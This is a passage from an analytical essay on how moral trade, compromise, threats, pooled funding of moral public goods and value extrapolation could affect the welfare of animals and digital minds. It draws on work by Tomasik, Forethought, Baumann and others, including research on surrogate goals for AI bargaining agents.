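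Welfarists and ecologists can do better by agreeing in advance. The welfarists could remove 60% of suffering wild animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They could also keep some members of every species and add robot animals that don't suffer when eaten. If both sides consider this about 60% as good as winning outright, it is better for each of them than an even chance of winning outright or getting nothing.

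The weaker side can also gain from a compromise. Tomasik considered a case in which the welfarists have only a 20% chance of winning, so the race is worth 20 to them and 80 to the ecologists. Assuming a simple curve for the available compromises, he found that the Nash bargaining solution gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88. The welfarists gain this much because they can concentrate on the changes that bother the ecologists least.

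They still get only about a third of what they want, and wild animals would keep suffering in any habitats they concede. Tomasik says compromises depend on each side's power, which he sums up as "might makes right". He dislikes this but sees no way around it. In the running example everyone has equal influence, but in a real trade a billionaire who cared about hens could buy far more protection for them than thousands of equally committed poorer people.

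Some parties would rather gamble than compromise. Tomasik gives the example of someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If M is the total amount of matter, getting half of it would be worth M²/4 to this person, while a 50% chance of getting all of it would have an expected value of M²/2. Tomasik thinks such values are rare.

### Trade in a very rich future

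*Convergence and Compromise*, by Forethought, examines how far trade could take humanity towards a very good future once AI has made it enormously rich. Some present obstacles to trade would shrink. Advanced AI might make contracts unbreakable, which would solve the problem of factual trust, or whether each side will keep its promise. AI representatives could also search for deals that people wouldn't have time to find. But a contract that binds Paul to vegetarianism still wouldn't show whether he would have eaten meat without it.

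The most promising deals are between people who want different resources. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a pleasant, fairly conventional society, while a small group wants as much total happiness as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the small group took every other reachable galaxy, both would get nearly everything they wanted.

To see how much this depends on what the majority wants, suppose the 100 units in Case 2 are star systems, 20 near Earth and 80 far away. Everyone starts with an equal share of each, so the ten cosmopolitans own 2 nearby systems and 8 distant ones. They don't mind where non-humans live, so they value all systems equally.

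- If the 90 have no use for distant systems, the ten could exchange their 2 nearby systems for all 72 distant ones that the 90 own. Non-humans would get 80.
- If the 90 always want more, and value a distant system half as much as a nearby one, they would give up at most 4 distant systems for those 2. Non-humans would get at most 12.
- If the 90 always want more and value all systems equally, there is nothing to exchange. Non-humans would get 10.

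The gains are therefore large when the majority's wants have a limit and small when both sides have linear values. Forethought expects linear values to become more common, because people who get richer will spend more on whatever they never tire of, whether or not it is altruistic. It roughly guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with linear values as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist of the right kind, these altruists would still control only about 1% of the resources held by people with linear values.

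The timing of the bargain matters for the same reason. People who bargained today might be content with a guarantee of long life and comfort, and leave most distant resources to others. Once they had long life and comfort, they would bargain for those resources too.

Sometimes one resource can serve two aims, so nobody has to divide it. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they could create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise. Tomasik's robot animals are a similar idea, since they would give the ecologists something like wildlife while avoiding most of the suffering that concerns the welfarists. But two groups with linear values and exact requirements are unlikely to find a combination that suits both.

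People with similar aims may have less to offer each other than people with different aims. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both value worship but follow different gods, and no single act can honour both gods. Either of them could trade more easily with Claudia, who cares about the environment. Two groups of cosmopolitans could face the same problem if both wanted to fill galaxies with happy minds but disagreed about which kind of mind was best.

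### Preventing harm and creating happy lives

Forethought thinks a minority could greatly improve the lives of digital minds, even if most people cared little about them, as long as the improvements took few resources. Suppose the 90 spend their 90 units on projects that rely on digital workers, and workers who don't suffer need 1% more resources to do the same job. The ten could supply the extra 0.9 of a unit themselves and keep their other 9.1.

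If the minority used that 0.9 of a unit to create new happy beings instead, it would get only 0.9 of a unit's worth of happy lives. Trading it for better treatment would change conditions across all 90 of the majority's units. Tomasik proposed deals of this kind, in which people who want to reduce suffering give up stars and planets in return for others using slightly more resource-intensive software that doesn't suffer.

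Trade can therefore do much more to prevent harm than to create happy lives. Creating lives competes with everything else people could do with the same resources, so if the others have linear values, the cosmopolitans must give up about one unit of their own resources for each additional unit they want used this way. Someone who mainly wants to prevent cruelty might get nearly all of what they want even in a society where hardly anyone agrees with them, but someone who wants as many happy beings as possible probably won't.

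Preventing harm sometimes takes a lot of resources, though. If the humane workers needed 20% more resources, preventing all the harm would take 18 units, and the ten could supply just over half of that even if they gave everything they had. It would be harder still to trade with people whose whole aim was to own and dominate artificial people, as in Yudkowsky's "selfish bastards" case.

Trade also requires that people who care about non-humans own something and that the law allows the deal. If a handful of people held all the power, none of them might care about non-humans. A majority could also ban things it has little use for but a minority values highly, as most rich countries have done with MDMA and psychedelic drugs. Most Americans in the AIMS survey favoured a ban on developing sentient AI, which would prevent suffering but also the happy digital lives that some cosmopolitans want to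 create.

### Threats

Someone indifferent to animals can exploit other people's concern for them without wanting any animal to suffer. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether he agrees or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

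In Case 1, each of the ten gained 0.10 from the trade, or 1.0 altogether. Suppose one of the 90 now threatens to start a second practice, just as harmful as the first, unless the ten give up another 0.05 each. The practice would not benefit him. Each of the ten would lose 0.20 if he went ahead, so giving in looks sensible. But if they also give in to a second person who makes the same demand, they will have lost everything they gained from the trade, and 88 others could still try it. If they refuse and one person carries out the threat, they lose 2.0 altogether, twice what they gained from the trade.

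An honest seller and an extortionist can look the same to the buyer. Both offer to stop hurting animals in exchange for payment, but they differ in what they would have done if nobody had been willing to pay. This is the problem of counterfactual trust again, but mistakes here have much worse consequences. Paying may also encourage further demands.

Alice could instead threaten to withhold something good, such as a nature reserve she had planned. Forethought considers this less worrying, because threatening to do specific harm usually gives more leverage for the same resources. Digital minds might be especially useful to extortionists, since anyone with enough computing power could create victims to threaten.

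Threats that people carry out could outweigh everything gained from trade. Suppose carrying out threats uses up 1% of all resources, and the other 99% produce as much good as possible. If harms and goods of the same size count equally, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 of its maximum, a small loss. If harms count 100 times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 100 × 0.01 = −0.01, worse than nothing. Many people who care about suffering give harms extra weight, though not necessarily that much.

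Even if nobody carried out a threat, extortion could transfer most of the cosmopolitans' resources to people who don't share their concern. Forethought suspects that people with good values would be less willing to make threats, so the cosmopolitans would bear most of the losses.

### Possible safeguards

The obvious remedy is to make threats illegal. Existing laws cover extortion, blackmail and contracts signed under duress, but Forethought notes that they don't prevent every threat that could destroy a lot of value. It may be hard to define illegal threats objectively. Protection for animals has a particular gap, because a law against threatening to commit crimes doesn't cover threats to mistreat animals in legal ways.

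Bob could commit to never giving in. If Alice believed him, she would have no reason to threaten the animals. But his commitment would deprive her of a possible gain, so she might hurt the animals to punish him and discourage others from making the same commitment. Firm commitments can also be incompatible. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done.

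Baumann proposed giving threateners a harmless target in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Suppose an AI acts for Bob. He could make it care as much about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across as about preventing cruelty to animals. Alice could then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to harm animals. If the AI refused her demand and she carried out the threat, she would produce a useless metal sphere and no animal would suffer.

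Bob would still lose resources whenever the AI gave in to a threat, leaving him less to spend on protecting the animals, but this matters less to them than being spared. Baumann wanted the AI to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way, so that Alice would have no reason to resist the change.

The decoy has to be about as attractive a target as the animals. If making spheres takes many resources and hurting animals takes few, Alice will threaten the animals. If spheres are too easy to make, Bob will face more threats than before. Baumann argues in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that this balance is difficult to strike because neither side fully knows what resources the other's actions require, so Bob may have to make the decoy more tempting than necessary and accept some extra losses.

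Alice must also believe that the AI cares about preventing platinum spheres. People usually judge what someone values by what they do, but Bob's AI would help animals and do nothing about platinum. Any effort it did put into preventing spheres would be wasted. Baumann hoped that AI systems could be built so that others could inspect their goals directly.

Decoys are also harder to use when several people share the same concern. If the ten cosmopolitans each chose a different decoy, a threatener might still prefer to threaten hens, because that would put pressure on all ten people instead of one. The ten would need to coordinate their decoys so that a threat against the decoys also put pressure on all of them.

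There is now some experimental evidence that language models can follow such a policy. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, wrote 101 scenarios in which someone makes a threat, and tried to get models to treat a threat to burn money exactly like a threat to spend the same amount on harming the user. Telling the models to do this worked poorly, but training them on examples worked much better.

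A three-step method did the same. A model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrote the threat as an ordinary one, then responded to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that didn't mention the decoy. This method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for other reasons, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, while a simple instruction without step-by-step reasoning changed it by more than 10.

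These results cover only part of the problem. The models could only give in or refuse, and every threat had an obvious equivalent. The experiments measured how the target responded, not whether a threatener would switch to the decoy. In a real dispute, the target might fight back or a third party might get involved, and it would be harder to say what counted as responding "in the same way".

Center on Long-Term Risk classes decoys as safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave them all better off whatever their original strategies. It expects advanced AIs to adopt such measures by default, but is not certain they will. If failed negotiations did less damage, the parties might demand more, much as insured people take more risks. Decoys might work only if an AI adopted them before making any other bargaining commitments. A developer might also sensibly forbid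 an AI to change its values without human approval, but that rule could prevent the AI from adopting a decoy when no human was available.

No safeguard yet reliably prevents this kind of extortion. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* concludes that if people can't prevent threats, the future could lose much of its value or end up worse than nothing. Trade is therefore a riskier way to protect animals than the arithmetic of Case 1 suggests, especially if people who care about them become known for paying.

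### Whether protection should have to be bought

Many people would object to the trade in Case 1 even if it worked perfectly. If the practice is cruel, the ten shouldn't have to pay the 90 to stop it, just as we don't expect people who oppose assault to compensate those who commit it. In Pelc's first survey, 17% of those who considered the abortion version said their main concern was that people shouldn't make deals based on political or moral beliefs, and another 12% said it was that they would be betraying their own beliefs.

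People may object less to a moral trade if it doesn't involve money. Tomasik cites research on sacred values, the things people refuse to put a price on. Offering people money to compromise on such a value tends to make them less willing to do so, but they are more open to compromising in return for a concession on another sacred value. Victoria and Paul's deal, in which each helps the other's cause, might therefore be easier to accept than a cash payment.

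Ord's main reply is that society already gives people selfish reasons to behave well. It threatens murderers with prison, and we don't think a life is less worth saving when only fear of prison stopped the would-be murderer. A moral view that approves of this should also see some value in paying people to stop doing wrong. Ord adds, following Aristotle, that people can acquire a virtue by practising it, so Paul might come to care about animals after years of not eating them.

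This answers the complaint that Paul is acting for the wrong reasons, but not the complaint about who pays, because prison puts the burden on the murderer while a trade rewards the person who does harm. A more practical reply is that the ten can pay without accepting that the arrangement is fair. If they can't get a ban, refusing to trade leaves the hens in their cages, and the ten can still campaign for a ban after paying.

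Who has to pay depends on what happens without a deal. Suppose the law already banned the practice, and the 90 had to buy permission from the ten. The 90 would offer at most 0.9 in total, and the ten would want at least 2.0, so they wouldn't reach a deal. The practice would stay banned. The original trade also ends the practice, but the ten have to pay 1.0 for it.

Even then, the hens would be safe only because the ten valued protecting them more than the 90 valued the practice. If the practice were worth 0.03 to each of the 90, together they could offer up to 2.7, and the ten would gain by selling them permission to hurt the hens.

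## Weak concern held by many: paying for non-human welfare together

In the trades so far, a few people who cared a great deal paid many who didn't care at all. In reality, concern for animals is mostly weak and widely shared, and few people care a lot. Suppose all 100 people in the running example would like non-humans to live well, but each cares far more about their own projects. Each might then spend everything on those projects and nothing on non-humans. Even so, all 100 might prefer that everyone give up their projects and pay for non-human welfare instead.

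### Why nobody pays alone

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) found the same difficulty in charity. Poverty distressed him, but he would be "benefited equally whether I or someone else pays for its alleviation". People might therefore all be willing to give if everyone else did, but might give less without that assurance. Public pressure can provide the assurance in a small community, but Friedman thought this much harder in a large, impersonal one. For this reason he accepted taxation to relieve poverty, although he generally wanted governments to do less.

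Forethought credits Friedman with first identifying the pattern, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano with the term "moral public good". This is something that many people want for moral reasons and that each of them values no matter who pays for it, such as an end to factory farming. With an ordinary public good, such as street lighting, the people who pay also use it themselves. Someone who wants hens out of cages gains nothing personally from the hens' release, but gets what they wanted whether or not they paid.

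This creates a free-rider problem. People would rather pay their share than see nothing happen, but they would most like others to pay while they keep their own money. The only benefit that goes solely to the giver is the warm feeling of having helped.

### How pooling multiplies weak concern

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor (Forethought, 2026) modelled how much people could gain by solving this problem. Their simplest case adds numbers to the earlier example of galaxy owners, who choose between copies of themselves and a common good, such as flourishing civilisations. A million people each own one galaxy, have linear values, and value their own copies a thousand times as much as the same amount of the common good.

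Acting alone, everyone makes copies. If they all agree to use their galaxies for the common good instead, each person gives up one galaxy of copies and gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much per galaxy. Since 1,000,000 / 1,000 = 1,000, everyone does a thousand times better by their own standards.

More generally, suppose each contributor values a unit of the common good at 1/k of a private unit. If n people each contribute one private unit, each loses 1 and gains the equivalent of n/k, so pooling benefits each of them when n is greater than k.

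Suppose each of the 100 people in Case 2 has one of the 100 units, and k is 50. If all 100 care slightly, pooling is worth 100/50 = 2 to each of them, twice what they would get by keeping their unit. Non-humans receive all 100 units, and nobody has a reason to object. If only 40 people care, pooling is worth 40/50 = 0.8 to each of them, less than the 1 they would get by keeping their unit, so they don't pool and non-humans get nothing.

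Under the Nash bargaining solution, ten committed cosmopolitans got only ten units for non-humans. A society of 100 people who care slightly can give non-humans ten times as much, even though its total concern is a fifth as large (100 × 1/50 = 2, compared with 10 × 1 = 10). If ten of the 100 were committed cosmopolitans, they would not help the society reach the threshold, because they would spend their units on non-humans anyway, so at least 51 of the other 90 would still have to join.

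Forethought's fuller version adds ordinary needs. Each person's satisfaction is

uᵢ = √xᵢ + 0.025yᵢ + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where xᵢ is what person i spends on basics such as food and shelter, yᵢ is what they spend on private ends such as copies of themselves, and g is everybody's total spending on the common good. The world has 10 billion people and $100 trillion, and a unit of anything costs $1.

| Who controls the money | Basics | Private ends | Common good |
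|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | $100 trillion, less $400 | $0 |
| 10 billion people, equally, without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, equally, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

An extra dollar on basics is worth 1/(2√xᵢ) to a person who has already spent xᵢ dollars on them. At $400, this falls to 0.025, the value of a dollar on private ends. Without coordination, everyone therefore spends $400 on basics and the rest on private ends. With coordination, when each person gives a dollar, the common good receives $10 billion, which is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to each of them. This is twice the value of a dollar on private ends, so people spend $100 on basics, nothing on private ends, and give the rest to the common good.

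The change is abrupt at the threshold k, which is 5 billion here. A deal among 4.9 billion people would fail, but one among slightly more than 5 billion would move all of their spending on private ends to the common good. Forethought considers a k of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. Once a society is past the threshold, how much people care about the common good hardly matters, and which good they have in common matters much more.

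### Eggs as a test

California's vote for cage-free eggs may be a real case of pooling. Woolley (2026), in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, combined shop sales with results from 19,061 voting precincts. Based on the sales data, the median shopper seemed willing to pay 11 cents extra for a dozen cage-free eggs, while the average premium was $1.06.

Woolley then estimated how much support for the ban fell where it would raise shoppers' expenses more. The raw data showed no such effect, which he attributes to a link between higher expenses and stronger concern for hens. Support did fall when he used only price differences caused by how supermarket chains stock their shops. He estimated that the median voter valued the measure at about $20 a year, with about $17 for the improvement in hens' lives across the state and the rest for the voter's own eggs.

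These figures give a rough value for k. Californians ate about 12 billion eggs a year, and about 70% of them, or 700 million dozen, came from caged hens. Spreading $17 over those eggs gives about 0.0000024 cents per dozen. The premium, less the 11 cents the shopper would pay anyway, is about 39 million times as much. California had about 40 million people, so a ban that covered everyone was barely worthwhile for this voter, and a pledge by half the state's shoppers would not have been.

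Woolley's model predicts 64% support, close to the actual 63%, but this is a weak test because he fitted the model to the same vote. He also can't tell whether people wanted hens to have better lives or just enjoyed voting for that. The enjoyment would be a private good, so it would give people no reason to pool their money. The snack experiment by Paul and his co-authors also counts against the public-good explanation. Vukina and colleagues note that its results gave some support to a different explanation, that people wanted to conform.

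The same split between votes and purchases occurs with other causes. Vukina et al. report that Michigan voters approved refundable deposits on drinks containers by 64% to 36% in 1976, when returnable containers made up less than 15% of beer purchases.

In Forethought's model, people with weak concern for the common good spend nothing on it when they act alone. An AI that learned values from purchases therefore couldn't distinguish them from people who don't care at all.

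### Why voluntary contracts struggle

An obvious solution is an assurance contract, in which people agree to pay only if enough others do. If everyone must sign, each person knows that refusing would end the deal, but this also means that one stubborn or confused person can end it for everyone.

Requiring 90% of people to sign makes the contract less fragile but brings back free-riding, because a person's signature changes the outcome only if the others are exactly one signature short. Forethought modelled 1,000 people who each value the common good at 1% of a private good and decide separately whether to sign. When each person signs with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between signing and refusing, the contract succeeds about a third of the time. The same calculation for the society of 100, with k at 50, gives about a 1% chance of success.

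Larger gains make the contract more likely to succeed, but they may have to be enormous. With 100 million people who value the common good at 0.1% of a private good, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it at 0.001% of a private good, the contract succeeds only 0.001% of the time, even though each person would gain $900 for every $1 they paid. Some economists have proposed paying signers a small sum if a contract fails. This makes signing slightly more attractive, but people can still hope that the contract succeeds without them.

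Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, are more optimistic about deals in general. They expect AI to make agreements much easier to reach and enforce, so that people can bargain to efficient outcomes. The Coase theorem in economics predicts such outcomes when bargaining has no transaction costs. But Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, pointed out that people first have to decide whether to take part, and only those who do will bargain.

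In the society of 100, if 99 people attend the negotiation and pool their units, the person who stays at home keeps a private unit and also enjoys the result, for a total of 1 + 99/50 = 2.98. Attending would give that person only 2. People therefore have a reason to drop out until 51 remain, when losing one more would end the deal. Each of the 51 gets 51/50 = 1.02, just 0.02 more than they would get by keeping their unit, so even a slight expense or inconvenience would keep them away. Dixit and Olson likewise found that very small transaction costs prevented the efficient outcome in their model.

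Real people may do better than Dixit and Olson predicted. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* reports an experiment on the same kind of game, in which outcomes fell short of full efficiency, but by less than predicted.

Advanced technology could also create new ways to free-ride. Forethought imagines someone who expects a deal and alters their own mind beforehand so that they no longer care about the common good. The organiser would leave this person out, knowing they would refuse, and others would pay. If everybody did this, nobody would be left to pay. That would be worse for non-humans than an ordinary failed contract, because people would also have stopped caring about them.

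The organiser could commit in advance to including everyone who had ever cared, so that changing your mind would end the deal rather than just release you from it. But people might change their minds before the organiser committed, which could start a race to act first. Forethought doubts that any voluntary scheme fully escapes these problems, though it spent less time on schemes with several rounds, where people can see who has already paid.

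An AI that acted on everyone's combined values would not need a contract. In the society where all 100 people care slightly about non-humans, both adding up values and the Nash solution give non-humans all 100 units, and nobody can opt out of contributing. People could still free-ride by hiding their concern if the AI relied on what they reported.

### Taxes and the spread of power

Taxation also prevents people from opting out, and Forethought considers it the best way now available to fund moral public goods. Forethought favours spreading power widely, under governments that can tax people for common goods they vote for.

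Power has to be widespread because the threshold is a number of people who control resources. If 20 people owned all 100 units and k were 50, pooling would multiply each person's contribution by only 20/50 = 0.4, so they would keep everything. Spreading power is not enough by itself, because millions of independent communities with no common authority to tax them could each leave the others to pay.

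Goldstein and Salib add a reason for leaders to cooperate. They draw on selectorate theory, which explains government spending by how many supporters a leader needs. A leader who needs few supporters can buy them with private rewards, but one who needs many can win them more cheaply with public goods. Suppose a leader has 100 units to spend and needs 51 supporters. Private rewards would give each supporter about 1.96 units (100/51), while spending everything on non-human welfare would be worth 2 units to each if k is 50. If the leader needed only ten supporters, each could get 10 units, and non-humans would get nothing.

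This is encouraging only if supporters want the leader to help non-humans. Most public goods, such as roads and schools, also benefit voters personally, so providing them will often win votes more efficiently than improving hens' lives.

A tax can also succeed where no voluntary deal would, because indifferent people pay too. Suppose 60 of the 100 care slightly, k is 80, and each contributor pays one unit. A deal among the 60 would be worth 60/80 = 0.75 to each, so they would refuse it. A tax on everyone would be worth 100/80 = 1.25 to each of the 60, so it would pass by 60 votes to 40. The other 40 would each lose a unit and get nothing they value. Friedman worried about a majority taxing an unwilling minority for its own benefit, particularly if the recipients could vote for the tax. Hens can't vote, but the 40 could still fairly complain, and adding up the humans' values would support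 their complaint.

If only 40 people care and k is 50, a tax on everyone would be worth 2 to each of those 40, but they would lose the vote. They also can't make a private deal work, so non-human welfare gets no funding.

### When the results reverse

Forethought is unsure what people will want in a far richer future, so it checked several kinds of preference. The figures show how many of the 100 units go to non-humans under each kind, and how much that number depends on what people want.

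| What each person wants | One person controls everything | 100 people who act alone | 100 people who pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear values, k = 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Square-root values, with non-human welfare weighted at 1/50 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 3.8 |
| To spend a fixed 2% on non-humans | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| At most 1 private unit, with k = 200 | 99 | 0 | 0 |

With square-root values, pooling still helps, but non-humans get about 4 units instead of 100. People keep most of their resources because the first units they use privately are worth so much to them. One person who controls everything also gives more than 100 people each acting alone, because they run out of good private uses sooner.

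If people always spend a fixed share of their income on good causes, pooling makes no difference. Forethought thinks this fits much present behaviour, since people who learn that charities are far more effective than they thought rarely give a much larger share. Woolley's results suggest that concern for hens works differently, because the median shopper would pay much more to change the whole market than to buy better eggs alone. But the sums were small, and people might be less flexible with most of their income.

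Spreading power does the most damage when private wants are limited and k is high. A single ruler who wants only one unit for themselves gives the other 99 to non-humans. If 100 people own one unit each, they each use their own unit, because pooling all 100 would be worth only 100/200 = 0.5 to each person. If Forethought is wrong to expect linear values to drive most spending in a very rich future, the case for spreading power could fail even where people can coordinate.

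### Whose happy lives

People may agree that happy lives are good but disagree about whose lives count. When they pool resources, they may not fund the good with the widest appeal, because some may value a narrower good much more. In an example from Forethought, a nationalist values a benefit to the nation 100 times as much as a good that everyone wants. The nationalist would rather pool with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people, because the larger group is only 10 times as big.

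Preference for one's own species could have the same effect. Suppose each of the 100 people values a unit spent on non-human welfare at 1/50 of a private unit, and a unit spent on flourishing human communities at 1/20. Pooling would then be worth 100/50 = 2 to each person if it went to non-humans and 100/20 = 5 if it went to human communities. They would choose human communities, and non-humans would get nothing, even though all 100 people care about them. Forethought worries about this outcome because non-human minds might get more joy or fulfilment from the same resources.

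Weak concern could still improve the chosen project. If the human communities relied on digital workers, and one of the 100 units could stop those workers from suffering, each person would lose only 1/20, or 0.05, by using it that way. If people valued preventing the harm from one unit of the project as much as one unit of non-human welfare, the protection would be worth 99/50, or about 2.

Forethought also considers evidential cooperation in large worlds, a stranger kind of cooperation that might favour non-humans more. The idea is that a vast enough universe contains many agents who make decisions much as you do. Your choice can't affect theirs, but it is evidence of what they will choose. If you fund something only you value, they will probably fund things only they value, which are mostly worthless to you. If you fund something all of you value, you can expect many of them to do the same,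 so free-riding no longer makes sense. Because these agents could include aliens and AIs with very different minds, they might settle on welfare in general instead of human welfare. The argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, and Forethought's researchers disagree about how large the effect would be.

A pooled fund can also pay for things that are bad for non-humans. For example, people might agree to preserve vast areas of wild nature, along with the suffering of the animals that live there.

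The ten committed cosmopolitans could lose more than anyone from a tax. Without one, they would spend their ten units on non-humans. If the other 90 voted to tax everything for human communities, those ten units would go to human communities too. If the tax instead let each person choose which common good to fund, the ten could still spend their units on non-humans. Nobody could keep the money for private ends, but the 90 would still direct their units to human communities.

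## Whether reflection would widen or narrow concern

So far, each rule has been applied to people's current concern for non-humans. CEV would extrapolate that concern before combining it with other people's, and any change could matter more than the choice of rule. In Case 1 of the running example, a majority vote would end the harmful practice if reflection led 41 of the 90 indifferent people to oppose it. Adding up strengths already ends the practice, but would keep it if reflection cut each cosmopolitan's weight from 0.20 to below 0.09. In Case 2, under the Nash bargaining solution, non-humans would gain one unit for every indifferent person who became a cosmopolitan and lose one for every cosmopolitan who became indifferent.

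### What each kind of reflection could do

In Yudkowsky's definition, extrapolated people know more, think faster, have grown up farther together and are more like the people they wished they were. They would presumably also understand themselves better. Each of these changes could widen or narrow their concern for non-humans.

Knowing more would probably make people care more about hens. Someone who understood exactly how a caged hen lives and what she feels would find it harder to ignore her. But the same person might stop worrying about insects, or about a chatbot that seems sad, if they learned that neither feels anything.

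Real people also have a motive to avoid some of these facts. Many care about animals and eat them anyway, which psychologists call the meat paradox. In 2012 Bastian and others argued that people reduce this tension by denying that the animals they eat have much of a mind. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated two of the original studies in *Revisiting The Motivated Denial Of Mind To Animals Used For Food* and found support for this idea. An extrapolation that gave everyone accurate beliefs would remove the denial wherever it is mistaken, which is a good reason to expect more concern from idealised people than from real ones.

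Thinking faster would expose people to more arguments. In the best known in this area, the philosopher Peter Singer holds that equal suffering deserves equal weight, and that ignoring pain because of the sufferer's species is as arbitrary as ignoring it because of race. Other philosophers start from what their readers already believe. James Rachels, for example, argued that causing unnecessary pain is wrong and that animals on factory farms suffer such pain, so most people should already object to factory farming.

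An argument of this kind shows only that a person's beliefs conflict. Someone who thinks a baby's pain matters enormously and a pig's similar pain hardly at all could resolve the conflict by caring more about the pig or by adopting a principle that favours humans as such. Forethought points out that people would have to decide for themselves how to resolve such conflicts and whether to care about consistency at all.

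Self-knowledge could also either widen or narrow concern. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider what happens when people learn where their values came from. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments compare natural selection to the pill, because it shaped our values regardless of whether they were correct.

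Some philosophers use this argument against favouring our own species. One of them, François Jaquet, traces that preference to tribalism. Dale and Saad suggest that a bias against digital minds might likewise reflect which partners our ancestors could cooperate with. But they warn that an AI that rejected speciesism on these grounds might also reject the importance of friends and family. Compassion also has an evolutionary history. If sympathy for a calf is a by-product of the instinct to look after babies, someone who distrusted every evolved feeling would have to distrust that sympathy too. The conclusion of the most ambitious version of the argument is that all our values are mistaken beyond repair, which would leave nothing worth extrapolating.

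If they grew up together, the ten cosmopolitans and the other 90 people could influence each other. Forethought notes that pressure to conform can eventually change what people sincerely believe. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People who cared about animals could lose that concern in the same way if they grew up among a majority who didn't share it.

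Many meat-eaters may wish they were kinder to animals, while others may wish they were less squeamish. An AI that extrapolated each of them towards the person they wanted to be would strengthen compassion in the first group and weaken it in the second.

### Reasons to expect more concern

Many of the usual defences of eating meat look unlikely to survive much thought. Psychologists sort them into claims that eating meat is necessary, normal, natural or nice. *Educational Interventions and Animal Consumption*, by Feltz, Caton and colleagues, used a questionnaire built on these four claims. Whether meat is necessary for health is a factual question that better information would settle. Whether eating it is normal depends on what everyone else does, so this defence would weaken as others changed their minds. The appeal to what is natural seems weak because many natural things are ones nobody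 defends. The last defence is that meat is nice to eat, but a rich society might be able to provide that pleasure without animals.

Wealth could also bring out concern that people already have. Suppose someone values x units spent on themselves at the square root of x, and values each unit spent on non-humans at 0.01. They will spend their first 2,500 units on themselves, because each of those units adds more than 0.01. With 2,000 units, they give nothing to non-humans. With a million units and the same values, they give 99.75%.

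Forethought accepts that altruistic spending will probably take a larger share of resources in future, but doubts that it will take most of them. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their capital, yet they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. Some self-interested wants may never be satisfied, and altruists may favor causes other than animals. The argument from wealth is much stronger in Case 1, where the 90 get only a minor benefit from the practice. If they could have the same eggs without hens, they would have no reason to keep the practice, and even very weak concern would be enough to end it.

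Optimists can also point to history. The nineteenth-century historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote that benevolence spread from the family to a class, then to a nation, a group of nations, all humanity and finally animals. Singer opened *The Expanding Circle* with this passage. If people widened their concern because they reasoned better, then extrapolation, which involves much more reasoning, should continue the trend.

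### Reasons to doubt it

Moret draws the opposite lesson from humanity's record. He imagines a version of CEV that extrapolates only men, in a world where men have treated everyone else as humans treat farmed animals, causing them unbearable suffering and killing nearly all of them before adulthood. That history would give us more reason to expect a bad result from extrapolating men. Humans have treated animals this way for what he calls the "almost negligible benefit of taste pleasure", so he thinks we should lower our expectations of human reflection too. He adds that people tend to care most about those close and similar to them, and hens and digital minds are more distant from us than other humans are.

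Factory farming should lower our confidence that reflection would make humans care about animals, but how much depends on how likely a species that would care on reflection is to build factory farms anyway. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that humans would care, and that a species that wouldn't care has a 99% chance of building factory farms. If a species that would care has a 30% chance of building them, our estimate falls to about 23%. If it has a 90% chance, because hardly anyone stops to think about cheap meat, our estimate falls only to 48%. The gap between Californians' votes and their egg purchases suggests that people's habits are a poor guide to what they would endorse, so the smaller adjustment seems more reasonable. Moret doesn't need a large adjustment, because he argues that a superintelligence could allow so much suffering that even a small chance of indifference is a serious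 risk.

Forethought doubts that the historical expansion of moral concern tells us much about what reflection would do. The process that led to modern values also shaped us, so it isn't surprising that we think they are an improvement. Those values may have spread because the societies that held them won wars, or because they suited industrial economies, and neither cause may apply after advanced AI. Excluded humans also campaigned for their own inclusion, which animals can't do. Extrapolating people's values would include the arguments for inclusion but not the strikes and protests, and nobody knows how much the arguments would have achieved alone.

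The treatment of farmed animals has meanwhile become worse. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and by 2025 the industry was slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals. *The Moral Circle is not a Circle* argues that this probably wasn't a loss of concern, because farmed animals in the West were already well outside the moral circle. On this view, people didn't become more indifferent, but technology made their indifference more harmful. That leaves more room for optimism about reflection, although people would have to develop a concern they didn't have before.

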